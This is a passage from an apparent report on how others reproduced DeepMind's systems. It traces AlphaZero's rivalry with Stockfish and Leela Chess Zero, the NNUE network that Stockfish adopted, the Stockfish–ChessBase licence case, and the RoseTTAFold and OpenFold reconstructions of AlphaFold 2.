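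DeepMind ran further matches to test particular objections. Pete reports that the results were almost identical against the newest development version of Stockfish from January 2018. Stockfish won many more games when it had a strong opening book, though it still lost the match. In that test, Silver and colleagues made AlphaZero's opening moves slightly random to avoid duplicate games, which caused some extra losses. AlphaZero also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Stockfish came out ahead only when it had 30 times as much time as AlphaZero.

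AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish 8 was smaller when both programs had to start from openings used in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main public tournament for chess programs. A contributor to TalkChess' *Alphazero news* (2018) counted 17 wins, 75 draws and 8 losses for AlphaZero, which corresponds to a lead of 31 Elo points. The contributor guessed that Stockfish 10, then the current version, would have beaten Stockfish 8 by about 60 points from the same openings. Stockfish may therefore have caught up by the time DeepMind published its full paper, even though it did not yet use a neural network, but the contributor was not confident that Stockfish 10 would have won a direct match.

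Doggers asked leading grandmasters how much they would pay to be the only top player with access to AlphaZero. Maxime Vachier-Lagrave thought it would be worth "easily seven figures", and Sergey Karjakin suggested $100,000. Others saw little value. Fabiano Caruana expected slightly better openings and analysis, but pointed out that a well-prepared player still has to play good chess. Levon Aronian was content with a five-year-old program. DeepMind used AlphaZero to provide commentary on the 2018 world championship match, and two chess authors analysed thousands of its games for a book.

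### Leela Chess Zero

Romstad worried that hobbyists and ordinary companies would never be able to afford to train such a program, but thought that a large network of volunteers' computers might manage it. Within weeks another Stockfish developer, Gary Linscott, had started such a network for Leela Chess Zero, which adapted Leela Zero, the volunteers' copy of AlphaGo Zero, to chess. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* page, Linscott had also created Fishtest, which tests changes to Stockfish on volunteers' computers. The project began with a published method, working code for another game, and a founder who knew how to organise donated computing.

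Chess also needed less computing than Go. DeepMind's 5,000 self-play chips ran for nine hours and produced 44 million games. That is about five TPU-years, compared with at least 19 for Go. As in Go, volunteers' machines played the training games, and the developers started with small networks and moved up to one with 20 blocks.

In April 2018, when the Leela project was about two months old, Silver's *Leela Chess Zero* (2018) put the engine's rating at about 2700 on good hardware, the level of an elite grandmaster but hundreds of points below Stockfish. In August, Leela won TCEC's fourth division and finished third in the next one up.

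The full AlphaZero paper of December 2018 supplied details that Leela's developers had been guessing. One was how to value a move that the search has not yet tried. The PUCT formula, which selects the move to explore next, requires an average value for every move, and an untried move has none. Leela had used an estimate based on the position before the move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela in December* (2019) reports that AlphaZero treats untried moves as losing. This makes the search concentrate on moves it has already tried, and explore a new one only when the network gives it a high probability or the others have gone badly.

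The exploration setting in the same formula, which DeepMind's earlier papers had left out, was not fixed. Albert Silver describes a formula that widened the search as the number of positions grew. Leela's developers ran experiments prompted by the paper until about 17 December. They concluded that "AlphaZero parameters are good", and that changing settings during a training run made the results hard to interpret. They also blamed much of Leela's weak endgame play on the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a program picks its moves in training games.

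By then Leela was climbing through TCEC's fourteenth season, which had started in November. It won the third, second and first divisions, then came second in the top division, which earned it a place in the 100-game final against Stockfish. *TCEC14* (Haworth and Hernandez, 2019) reports that Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores and Leela on two Nvidia graphics cards. The score was level after 30 games and again after 48. Leela took the lead in game 49 and kept it until game 80, when Stockfish equalised. Stockfish won once more, in game 85, and took the match 50.5 to 49.5.

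Before the final, TCEC staged a bonus match modelled on the one in DeepMind's preprint. A recent Leela network played 100 games against Stockfish 8, winning 24, drawing 71 and losing 5. That is a lead of about 67 Elo points, compared with 100 for AlphaZero in its first match and 52 in its second. Stockfish had only 12 threads and a tiny hash table, so the result probably overstates Leela's strength. The match is still the closest thing to a direct comparison between AlphaZero and its copy, and it took place a little over a year after the preprint.

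Leela beat the then-current version of Stockfish 53.5 to 46.5 in the next season's final, which ended in May 2019 (Haworth and Hernandez 2019, *TCEC15*). It won 14 games and lost 7. If the two programs were equally strong and each decisive game were a coin toss, Leela would win at least 14 of 21 almost 10% of the time, so the match alone is weak evidence that Leela was better. Over both finals, Leela scored 103 points to Stockfish's 97, so it is safe to say the two were close in strength.

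The title then changed hands again. Leela finished third in season 16, behind Stockfish and AllieStein, another program with a neural network, and missed the final. It beat Stockfish 52.5 to 47.5 in the season 17 final in April 2020, and Stockfish won the season 18 final. Throughout these seasons, Stockfish used an evaluation function that people had written by hand. According to the Stockfish blog, version 11, the last release without a neural network, was 150 Elo points stronger than the version that lost to AlphaZero.

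The table collects these comparisons with Stockfish 8.

| Program | Lead over Stockfish 8 (Elo) | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, first match | 100 | Fixed time per move and small hash table |
| AlphaZero, second match | 52 | Stockfish had no opening book |
| AlphaZero, from TCEC openings | 31 | Only 100 games |
| Leela Chess Zero, early 2019 | 67 | Stockfish had 12 threads and a tiny hash table |
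| Stockfish 11 | 150 | Developers' own figure for their program |

A program's gains over its older versions often shrink against other opponents, so the last figure may overstate how well Stockfish 11 would have done against AlphaZero. Even so, the figure is nearly three times AlphaZero's lead in the fairer match. Stockfish had probably passed the published AlphaZero by 2020 without copying anything from it. Leela had probably passed AlphaZero too, since it beat a Stockfish of about that strength in April 2020. DeepMind may have stayed ahead in private for a time. Albert Silver reports that in late 2018 its head, Demis Hassabis, mentioned a newer and stronger AlphaZero.

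### Why chess engines had done without neural networks

Stockfish finds its moves by alpha-beta search, which saves time by skipping moves that cannot affect its choice. Suppose it has searched move A and found that the opponent's best reply leaves Stockfish half a pawn ahead. It then searches move B and finds a reply that wins Stockfish's queen. The opponent may have even better replies to B, but Stockfish need not search for them, because B is already worse than A. Stockfish can search much further ahead because it skips moves like this throughout the search.

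At the end of each line, the program scores how good the position is. Until 2020, Stockfish calculated this score from features that experts had chosen, such as each side's pieces, their mobility, the pawn structure and king safety. It multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results. This method was crude but very fast, which let Stockfish search deeper.

Silver and colleagues suggested one reason why neural networks had worked poorly with alpha-beta search. Alpha-beta picks out the single best line for each side, so one large error in evaluating a position can decide the move. AlphaZero's search averages the values of many positions, and errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. Silver and colleagues therefore questioned the common belief that alpha-beta was the better search for chess. Neural networks were also slower, and earlier programs that combined them with alpha-beta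 could not compete with programs that used handwritten evaluations. For Stockfish's developers, following AlphaZero would have meant giving up their program's alpha-beta search, its handwritten evaluation and its ability to run on ordinary processors.

### NNUE: a network small enough for alpha-beta

The solution came from computer shogi. In a April 2018 paper for that year's World Computer Shogi Championship, the programmer Yu Nasu described a kind of neural network that an ordinary processor could evaluate quickly enough for alpha-beta search. This kind of network became known as NNUE, the reversed initials of "efficiently updatable neural network".

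Most strong shogi programs then judged a position by adding up learned weights for arrangements of three pieces. After a move, they could subtract the weights of the arrangements that had disappeared and add those of the new ones, without recalculating the rest. But this sum gives an arrangement the same value in every position. Nasu (2018), in *EUNN*, wanted an evaluation that was about as fast but could recognise when a normally useful arrangement was wasted.

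Stockfish's first version of NNUE had four layers of weights, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish NNUE* page. Its inputs were yes-or-no facts, each combining the square of a king with the square of one other piece. For example, one input was 1 if White's king was on e1 and a white knight was on g1, and 0 otherwise. This pairing let the network value a piece differently depending on where the king stood.

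Each input represents a combination of the king's square (64 options), another piece's square (64) and that piece's type and color (10, since each side can have pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens). That makes 40,960 inputs, plus 64 left over from the shogi version, or 41,024. The network has one such set for White's king and one for Black's. Almost all the inputs are 0, because a chess position has at most 30 pieces besides the kings.

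Each input has 256 weights. For each king, the first layer adds together the weights of every input that is 1, along with a fixed starting value for each sum, to produce 256 numbers. The program keeps these totals in memory as the search moves from one position to the next. If v(p) is the list of totals for one king in position p, then after a move to position q:

v(q) = v(p) − weights of inputs that changed from 1 to 0 + weights of inputs that changed from 0 to 1

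Suppose White moves a knight from g1 to f3. In the set for White's king, the program subtracts the 256 weights for a white knight on g1 and adds the 256 for a white knight on f3. It does the same in the set for Black's king. The other pieces haven't moved, so their contributions remain correct.

The rest of the network is small. The program puts the 256 numbers for the side to move first, followed by the 256 for the other side. It then raises any negative number to zero and lowers any number above a fixed maximum to that maximum. This step lets the network represent judgements that a plain sum cannot, such as a piece being valuable only in combination with others. The 512 numbers pass through two layers of 32 numbers each and then a final layer that produces a single evaluation.

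A count of the arithmetic shows how much work this saves:

| Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|
| First layer, using all the inputs | 2 × 41,024 × 256 = about 21 million |
| First layer, using only the 30 pieces present | 2 × 30 × 256 = 15,360 |
| First layer, updating after an ordinary move | 2 × 2 × 256 = 1,024 |
| All later layers | 512 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 = 17,440 |

Most of the saving comes from skipping inputs that are 0. Updating the totals then cuts the remaining first-layer work to a fifteenth. A capture takes half as much work again, because the program must also subtract the captured piece's weights. A king move takes more work because it changes every input in that king's set, so the program has to rebuild the set's 256 totals from scratch. But in most positions the first layer, despite having more than ten million weights, takes less work than the small layers after it.

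Those later layers have no such shortcut, so Nasu kept them narrow and stored their weights as 8-bit integers. One instruction on a modern processor can multiply 32 of these at a time. A graphics card would not help with a network this small, because sending it a position and waiting for the answer would take too long. The network that Stockfish adopted roughly halved the number of positions it searched per second, but Stockfish was stronger because the better evaluations more than made up for the lost speed.

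NNUE differed too much from AlphaZero to be called a copy. Nasu's paper cites AlphaZero as the only program with a neural network known to play shogi at the top level, notes that it needed special hardware, and describes NNUE's structure as very different. AlphaZero's network detects patterns in small neighbourhoods of the board, and it proposes moves as well as evaluating positions. NNUE only evaluates positions, and alpha-beta search determines which moves to examine. The success of neural networks in Go had already encouraged other shogi programmers to try them, so DeepMind's results may have influenced the field indirectly. But the design that Stockfish later adopted solved the problem of speed, which DeepMind had avoided by changing the hardware and the search.

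### Stockfish adopts the network

Strong shogi programs that used NNUE, including YaneuraOu, already combined it with a search based on Stockfish's. In June 2019, YaneuraOu's author, Motohiro Isozaki, predicted that NNUE could make Stockfish about 100 points stronger. The same year, the shogi programmer Hisayori Noda, known as Nodchip, added it to Stockfish 10 as a demonstration and to give something back.

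Few chess programmers took much notice until May 2020, when Henk Drost drew attention to the project on a computer chess forum. Volunteers then trained and tested a series of networks. They had Stockfish search millions of positions to a moderate depth and taught the network to predict the resulting evaluations. As in AlphaZero's training, the network learned from search results, but the first results came from a strong program with a handwritten evaluation, so training didn't have to start from random play.

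Stockfish's developers merged the network into their main program on 6 August 2020, after two large tests against the handwritten evaluation. The Stockfish team reported the following results:

| Time for each side | Threads | Games | Wins | Draws | Losses | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds plus 0.1 a move | 1 | 60,000 | 24,193 | 27,264 | 8,543 | 92.8 |
| 20 seconds plus 0.2 a move | 8 | 40,000 | 12,756 | 24,567 | 2,677 | 89.5 |

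With so many games, the margin of error was only about two points in each test, and Isozaki's prediction had been close. In these tests, replacing one component of Stockfish improved it by nearly as much as AlphaZero's lead in its first match, and the new version ran on ordinary processors. But the games were very fast and the opponent was otherwise the same program, so the results do not measure the gain against Leela at tournament speed.

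Stockfish 12 followed on 2 September with the network switched on by default. Developers often test chess programs by playing pairs of games from the same opening, with colours reversed in the second. According to its release notes, Stockfish 12 would typically beat version 11 in at least ten times as many pairs as it lost. The download included the network, and users needed no graphics card.

NNUE had taken 27 months to get from Nasu's paper to the official Stockfish, much longer than volunteers took to start copying AlphaZero. The paper was in Japanese, apart from an English abstract, and was about another game, so someone had to notice NNUE and show that it worked in chess. AlphaZero had already beaten the best-known chess program, and the chess world knew about it. Secrecy and cost can't explain the delay, because Nasu had published the design and promised the code, and one person could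 train a good network within days.

Once Stockfish had adopted NNUE, other engines could quickly do the same. The NNUE code was easy to separate from the rest of the program, and by October 2020 a programmer named Maksim Korzh was publishing a video series on adding it to any chess engine. Korzh's own engine, BBC, and Daniel Shawul's *Scorpio* were among those with NNUE versions. TCEC's twentieth season began at the end of November, and in their report, *The 20th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC20*, the organisers looked forward to seeing what other engines would do after Stockfish's success. Romstad had feared in 2017 that machine learning would end the many small chess engines. But NNUE took so little computing power to train that their programmers could use it too, and five of that season's 39 entrants were new to the competition.

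### Training Stockfish on Leela's evaluations

The quality of an NNUE network depends partly on the evaluations it learns from, and Leela could supply better ones. Leela's large network was too slow for Stockfish to use during a game, but it could evaluate positions in advance, and Stockfish's small network could learn to imitate the results. This is a form of distillation, done with the full consent of Leela's developers.

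Leela Chess Zero's developers had always published their training data under a licence that let anyone use it. In *The importance of open data* (14 June 2021), they announced that Stockfish's newest network had been trained on that data. Stockfish 14, the next major release, used billions of positions evaluated by Leela and billions more evaluated by Stockfish. Against Stockfish 13, it won four times as many pairs of games as it lost. The Stockfish team called the freedom to combine the two collections "essential for the progress made".

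The improvement did not come from the new data alone, since the developers had also enlarged the network and allowed it to specialise in different phases of the game. They also had a new training program that used graphics processors to produce good networks in a couple of hours. Gary Linscott, the founder of Leela Chess Zero, was one of the two people who started that program. Know-how passed between the projects through him, as well as through published code and data.

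The exchange has continued on a much larger scale. For Stockfish 18, released in 2026, the developers automated their training process to handle over 100 billion positions of Leela's evaluation data. The new version is up to 46 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 17, partly because of new network inputs that encode which pieces are under threat and partly because of improvements to the search. It can examine more than 500 million positions a second on the most powerful machines. The Stockfish team says it continues to dominate engine tournaments.

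Leela has changed too. In 2022 its developers replaced the type of network that AlphaZero used with a transformer, the type used in large language models. Copying now went both ways, with Leela and Stockfish each soon building on the other's gains. Neither project had much to lose by sharing, because both gave their programs away. A company with a private chess program would have had to improve faster than the two projects combined.

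### The ChessBase case

Free code also makes it easy for a company to sell somebody else's program as its own. Stockfish's licence, version 3 of the GNU General Public License, allows anyone to copy, change and sell the program. But whoever distributes a version must tell users about their rights, give them access to the source code, and let them change the program and pass it on without paying royalties. A seller can therefore charge for a copy but cannot stop the buyer from giving it away.

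ChessBase, a German chess software company, sold Fat Fritz 2 and Houdini 6, two engines that contained Stockfish code, without meeting these conditions. Stockfish's developers accused the company of "claiming originality where there is none" in its advertising for Fat Fritz 2, according to Lichess' *Stockfish vs ChessBase, Round 1*. They also thought its changes to Stockfish added very little for the customer.

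Houdini owed part of its strength to Stockfish's code, although ChessBase had maintained for years that it was an original program. For several seasons, Houdini, Stockfish and Komodo had dominated TCEC's medals, so a spectator comparing the leading engines would have thought Houdini had nearly caught up with Stockfish independently.

In July 2021 Romstad and another leading developer, Stéphane Nicolet, sued ChessBase in Munich. They argued that the company had permanently lost its licence by repeatedly violating it. They asked the court to stop ChessBase from distributing Stockfish in any form and to make it pay their legal costs, according to Stockfish's *Public court hearing soon*.

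A hearing was set for July 2022, and the two sides settled that November. ChessTech's *Chessbase won’t have Stockfish for a year* (2022) reports that ChessBase admitted it had not complied with the licence and agreed not to sell anything containing Stockfish until 7 November 2023, after which it would get its licence back. Existing customers could keep using what they had bought. ChessBase paid no damages, and each side paid its own legal costs.

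ChessBase also promised to appoint someone to oversee its use of free software, to credit Stockfish in its products, and to publish a list of those that contained free software. An outside organisation, the Software Freedom Conservancy, would check that the source code ChessBase released was complete (Software Freedom Conservancy, *Stockfish*, 2022). According to the Stockfish team's announcement, any neural networks that ChessBase offered for use with Stockfish would have to carry the same licence or a compatible one. Without this term, a company could publish the code and keep the network to itself.

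The licence made it hard to turn a copy of Stockfish into an exclusive product, but only after volunteers had spent more than a year on a lawsuit, and it did not make copying itself harder. A company can still write its own program using the same ideas, since the licence covers Stockfish's code and not the principle of NNUE. A grandmaster's team could also improve Stockfish in secret and keep the better version for its own preparation, because the licence's obligations apply only when someone distributes the program.

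## Copying from an outline: RoseTTAFold and OpenFold after AlphaFold 2

Proteins are chains of small molecules called amino acids, and each chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. By late 2020 biologists knew the amino acid sequences of about 180 million proteins, but the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured shapes, held about 170,000. A program that could predict the shape from the sequence alone would close much of that gap, and researchers had been trying to write one for about 50 years.

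In November 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures far more accurately than any other program, but DeepMind gave only an outline of how it worked. Within seven months, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington had used the outline to build RoseTTAFold, which was nearly as accurate. DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code and weights a month later. Another group then retrained AlphaFold 2 from scratch, under the name OpenFold, and matched the original's accuracy.

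### AlphaFold 2 at CASP14

John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction, in 1994. For this contest, held every two years, the organisers choose proteins whose shapes laboratories have just worked out, or are about to, and have not yet published. Entrants receive only the sequences, so they cannot look up the answers. The main score is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a prediction puts close to the right place. AlphaFold 2's median score at CASP14 was 92.4. DeepMind's announcement of the result, *AlphaFold* (2020), cites Moult's view that a score of about 90 is competitive with laboratory methods.

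DeepMind's full paper, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), reports a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. The computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who later worked on OpenFold, had not expected such accuracy until the late 2020s. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (AlQuraishi, 2020), he notes that the leading groups at CASP usually finish close together, but AlphaFold 2 was best on 88 of 97 targets.

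### The five ideas DeepMind disclosed

DeepMind described AlphaFold 2 in a brief talk at the contest's online conference and published a diagram of it. After the previous contest, in 2018, DeepMind's talks on the first AlphaFold had been detailed enough for many groups to reproduce the results right away. AlQuraishi complained that this time the presentation "barely resembled a methods talk".

Most prediction programs begin by searching databases for related proteins and lining up their sequences. If two positions in the chain tend to change together from one species to another, they are probably in contact in the folded protein. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a three-track neural network*, the paper on RoseTTAFold, list five advances that DeepMind had described:

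1. The network read the aligned sequences themselves. Earlier programs first reduced them to statistics about pairs of positions.
2. It used attention, a technique that lets a network relate any two positions directly, however far apart they are in the chain. Earlier networks had used convolution, which combines information from small neighbourhoods.
3. It had two tracks, one for the sequences and one for a map of the distances between amino acids, and it passed information back and forth between them.
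4. Another part of the network then adjusted the positions of the atoms in three dimensions. This part was SE(3)-equivariant, meaning that if its input is rotated or shifted, its output rotates or shifts in the same way. The network therefore didn't have to learn every orientation separately.
5. Training ran end to end, so errors in the final structure led to corrections in every part of the network, including the part that read the sequences.

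A follower now knew what kind of network to build, but not how to connect its parts. The list also leaves out two methods that, according to Jumper and colleagues, improved accuracy considerably. One was recycling, in which the network takes its own output as input and refines it. The other was self-distillation, in which DeepMind used a trained network to predict about 350,000 structures, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and measured structures.

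### From two tracks to three

Baker's group had finished second at CASP14, so it already had a good prediction program, trRosetta, and people who understood the problem. Portside's *Deep Mind's AI for Protein Structure Is Coming to the Masses*, a reprint of a *Nature* news story, quotes Minkyung Baek, the computational chemist who led the work, as saying "I felt like I lost my job" after the contest. But DeepMind's talk had given her ideas to try.

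The group tested different combinations of the five ideas and many ways of passing information between the network's parts. The first success was a two-track network resembling the one DeepMind had outlined. It predicted structures considerably better than trRosetta, but not as well as AlphaFold 2.

Baek and colleagues then added a third track for the three-dimensional coordinates of the protein's backbone. AlphaFold 2 worked in three dimensions only after it had finished processing the sequences and distances. In RoseTTAFold, all three tracks exchanged information throughout, so a provisional shape could change how the network processed the sequences. The three-track network was more accurate than the two-track one, and because the two had identical training data and similar designs, the third track probably accounts for the improvement. The group came up with the third track itself, so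 RoseTTAFold was an independent reconstruction with an original part.

The three-track network needed so much memory that the group could not train it on large proteins whole. Instead, they trained it on two separate segments of a protein at a time, totaling 260 amino acids. To predict a full structure, RoseTTAFold processed many such pairs and averaged the results. Memory also limited it to the top 1,000 related sequences, when more than 10,000 were often available.

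Cropping did less harm than one might expect. DeepMind also trained on pieces of proteins, first 256 amino acids long and later 384, though it made predictions on whole proteins. Baek and colleagues found that RoseTTAFold was more accurate when it combined predictions for pieces than when it predicted the whole structure at once. They suspected that working in pieces helped it find the most relevant sequences for each region.

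RoseTTAFold could produce the final structure in two ways. One version passed the predicted distances and orientations to pyRosetta, older software that models every atom. The other was trained end to end and produced the backbone directly, using a published SE(3)-equivariant network. AlQuraishi and others had guessed that DeepMind's component was similar, partly because it had the same name. When DeepMind published the details, its component turned out to work quite differently.

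The wrong guess may not have mattered much. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (AlQuraishi, 2021), written after DeepMind's paper appeared, AlQuraishi said he was surprised by DeepMind's tests, in which AlphaFold 2 was almost as accurate without this component as long as it kept recycling. A follower working from an outline can't tell which of the leader's ideas are essential, and may spend months on one that isn't.

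### How close RoseTTAFold came

On the CASP14 proteins, RoseTTAFold clearly beat the two best automatic servers and the Baker group's own second-placed entry, so it would have placed second, behind AlphaFold 2. But the group ran this test after the contest and was comparing its designs on those same proteins, so the result may somewhat overstate RoseTTAFold's accuracy.

A second test, CAMEO, avoided this problem. It is a continuous version of the same kind of contest, and it sends prediction servers the sequences of newly measured proteins before the structures become public. Between 15 May and 19 June 2021, RoseTTAFold was more accurate than all the other servers on 69 proteins of medium or high difficulty. Baek and colleagues name SWISS-MODEL and their group's own earlier server among these rivals, but not AlphaFold, so the result doesn't show how far RoseTTAFold was behind DeepMind.

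The remaining gap made no difference for some purposes. Researchers often can't work out a protein's structure from X-ray measurements of its crystal unless they start with a fairly accurate model. Baek and colleagues took four sets of measurements that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and solved all four using RoseTTAFold's predictions. trRosetta's predictions were not accurate enough for any of them.

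RoseTTAFold also gained a small lead over AlphaFold 2 because it could predict the shape of several proteins bound together, which DeepMind had not designed AlphaFold 2 to do. To get around limited memory, the group had trained RoseTTAFold on separated segments, so it could handle the break between one protein chain and the next. In tests, the group gave it the sequences of two or three proteins that bind together, and it predicted the shape of the whole complex well. GeekWire, reporting on the release, noted that DeepMind's program had only been run on single proteins.

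RoseTTAFold also needed far less computing per prediction than AlphaFold 2 had used at the contest. According to AlQuraishi, Demis Hassabis said AlphaFold 2 had used 5 to 40 GPUs for hours to days, depending on the protein. DeepMind made the program much faster before releasing it.

| Program | Hardware | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 at CASP14 | 5 to 40 GPUs | Hours to days |
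| RoseTTAFold, backbone only | One gaming GPU | About 10 minutes |
| RoseTTAFold, all atoms | One gaming GPU, then 15 processor cores | 5 minutes, then an hour |
| AlphaFold 2 as released | One V100 GPU | About 1 minute per network |

The last three rows are for proteins of up to about 400 amino acids and leave out the search for related sequences, which took RoseTTAFold about an hour and a half. AlphaFold 2 normally runs five networks and keeps the prediction with the highest confidence, so its total is about five minutes.

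At the contest, AlphaFold 2 ran its network several times with different random selections of related sequences. DeepMind later found that this added almost no accuracy and that leaving it out made the network eight times faster. RoseTTAFold's lower computing needs were therefore an advantage over the November 2020 version of AlphaFold 2, but not over the version DeepMind released.

### Why it fell short

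Baek and colleagues suggest that RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 because of limited hardware, differences in design or training objective, and DeepMind's heavier use of computing for each prediction. DeepMind later made its predictions faster, which makes the last explanation unlikely. Baek also told *Nature* that her laboratory had no deep-learning engineers. Jinbo Xu, a computational biologist in Chicago who worked on neither program, credited DeepMind's success to engineering expertise and computing power.

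AlQuraishi puts more weight on the engineering. He had expected that DeepMind had used its huge computing resources to overcome difficulties, but the paper showed that careful software design had made this unnecessary. He thought universities would find that skill in software design harder to copy than any hardware.

The training figures support him to some extent. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 for about 11 days on 128 TPU cores, which it estimated were equivalent to 100 to 200 GPUs. That is about 3 to 6 GPU-years, much less than the 74 that Facebook used to copy AlphaGo Zero. But this counts only one training run. DeepMind trained several networks, and the failed experiments from its four years of work on AlphaFold must have used computing too.

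It is hard to say how long the field would have taken without DeepMind's outline. Soon after the contest, AlQuraishi guessed ten years and a friend guessed two. After reading the full paper, AlQuraishi settled on at least five or six. If that is roughly right, seeing the result and hearing five ideas saved Baker's group years of work. But these guesses were for matching AlphaFold 2, and RoseTTAFold only came close.

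### Did the copy hasten DeepMind's release?

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2020 | DeepMind announces the CASP14 result |
| 11 May 2021 | *Nature* receives DeepMind's paper |
| 15 May | RoseTTAFold begins making predictions for CAMEO |
| 15 June | Baker's group posts its preprint and opens a public server |
| A few days later | DeepMind promises scientists access to AlphaFold 2 |
| 12 July | *Nature* accepts DeepMind's paper |
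| 15 July | Both papers appear, and DeepMind releases AlphaFold 2 |

The timing suggests that RoseTTAFold put pressure on DeepMind. In November 2020 DeepMind promised a paper "in due course" and said it was exploring how to provide broader access, but it gave no dates. The preprint by Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track network*, opened with scientists' doubts about "if and when" they would get DeepMind's method. DeepMind promised access within days of the preprint and released its code within a month. *Nature* published DeepMind's paper as an unedited manuscript three days after accepting it, on the same day that *Science* published the paper on RoseTTAFold.

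But DeepMind had submitted its paper five weeks before the preprint appeared, according to the dates on the article by Jumper and colleagues. AlQuraishi, who reviewed it for the journal, found it "humorous" that people thought DeepMind had released its code in response to RoseTTAFold. He says DeepMind had planned the release long before the preprint. The *Nature* news story also reports that DeepMind had promised at the contest to make the software available, and the company had published code for its 2018 system. On the day of the release, Hassabis called it a first step towards keeping a pledge, in a statement quoted in Kahn's *DeepMind unveils how it solved a 50-year-old scientific challenge* (2021).

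The evidence that RoseTTAFold did not cause the release is stronger, because a reviewer was in a position to know what DeepMind intended and the submission date agrees with his account. RoseTTAFold may still have brought publication forward, but probably only by a few weeks and hardly by more than a few months, since DeepMind's paper was already under review. DeepMind may also have expected from the start that others would rebuild its program, which would have given it less reason to keep the method secret. The dates neither confirm nor rule this out.

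RoseTTAFold gave scientists something to use until DeepMind released AlphaFold 2. In its first month, about 500 people submitted more than 5,000 proteins to the RoseTTAFold server. DeepMind's release included trained weights and a prediction script (DeepMind, 2021), so anyone with suitable hardware could run AlphaFold 2 itself. A week later, DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory opened a free database of predicted structures for human proteins and those of 20 other organisms. For people who only wanted predictions, DeepMind's monopoly on this level of accuracy lasted seven and a half months and ended because DeepMind gave the program away.

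Moult expected rapid progress from then on. A *Science* news story, excerpted in Falconet's forum thread *RoseTTAFold* (2021), quotes him as saying that two years after such a breakthrough, "everyone is doing it as well if not better than before".

### OpenFold and the missing training code

DeepMind's release let people run AlphaFold 2 but not train it, because it omitted the training code and the aligned sequences used in training. The measured structures were public, but finding and aligning the related sequences for so many proteins takes a great deal of computing. Without the code and alignments, researchers could not easily adapt the program to a new task or study how it learned. DeepMind itself retrained AlphaFold 2 on protein complexes and got the best program of the time for predicting them. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) point out in *OpenFold* that for a while nobody else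 could do the same.

OpenFold reimplements AlphaFold 2 and supplies the missing training code. Its network performs the same calculations as AlphaFold 2's, so either program can use the other's weights. A companion project, OpenProteinSet, rebuilt the training data using newer versions of some sequence databases. The developers trained OpenFold on about 132,000 distinct measured structures and on predicted structures for about 270,000 further sets of aligned sequences.

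OpenFold learned partly by distillation, training on structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, the program it was copying. DeepMind had produced its own predicted structures with an earlier network, but OpenFold's developers could use the finished one because DeepMind had released the weights. OpenFold's success shows that outsiders could repeat the training with DeepMind's published method and weights, but not that they could have done it as easily without the weights.

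Ahdritz and colleagues compared OpenFold with AlphaFold 2 on nearly 200 CAMEO proteins and found almost the same accuracy. They later found the same on proteins from CASP15, the 2022 contest, though OpenFold had still been training during much of it. The lag was therefore roughly two years from DeepMind's result, or a little over one from the release of its method. The paper appeared in May 2024, so measuring by its date would overstate the lag. OpenFold fits Moult's forecast, and it also ran three to five times as fast as the original for most proteins and used less memory. The project later set out to reproduce AlphaFold 3 with OpenFold3.

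OpenFold's full training took about 50,000 GPU-hours, or 5.7 GPU-years. That is at the upper end of the rough estimate for one of DeepMind's runs, although the chips differed. In Go, KataGo had needed only a small fraction of the computing that earlier programs used. OpenFold had no such reduction because its developers were trying to reproduce AlphaFold 2 exactly, rather than reach the same accuracy with less computing.

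Most of OpenFold's accuracy came early in training. It reached about 90% of its final accuracy after 1,500 GPU-hours, or 3% of the total, and 95% after 2,500. Eight GPUs could complete 1,500 GPU-hours in about eight days, so a small laboratory could test a new design cheaply and pay for a full run only if the design looked promising. The network still needed the later training to learn finer physical details and to eliminate errors such as atoms placed too close together.

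### How much data the network needed

Because early training took so little compute, Ahdritz and colleagues could repeat it many times with less data. They measured accuracy with a score from 0 to 1 that compares the distances between nearby parts of the backbone in the predicted and measured structures. The network peaked at 0.83 when trained on all the data. With 10,000 randomly chosen protein chains, 7.6% of the total, it passed 0.81 in about a third of the training steps. These smaller runs used no structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, so its weights do not explain the result.

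OpenFold scored 0.64 even when trained on only 1,000 protein chains. The first AlphaFold, the best program at the 2018 contest, had a median score of 0.62 there after training on more than 100,000. The comparison is loose because the scores come from different sets of proteins, but it suggests that AlphaFold 2's design, which DeepMind had published, made up for having about a hundredth of the data.

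Variety in the data mattered more than quantity. The developers grouped proteins by the overall arrangement of their folds and removed whole groups from the training data. A network trained on about 6,400 protein chains from a tenth of the groups did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains chosen at random. The table shows how accuracy on a common set of CAMEO proteins fell as they removed more groups.

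| Share of fold groups kept for training | Average score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.786 |
| 10% | 0.678 |
| 5% | 0.567 |

All these networks were trained only briefly, and Ahdritz and colleagues warn that such networks fail to learn some rarer structural features. The networks also still had aligned sequences from very large public databases. Within those limits, a follower with a small but varied collection of structures could have come close to the accuracy of one with the whole archive. If DeepMind had had exclusive use of nine-tenths of the measured structures, its advantage would have been small as long as the remaining tenth was a representative sample.

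## Copying what the leader keeps back: AlphaFold 3 and IsoDDE

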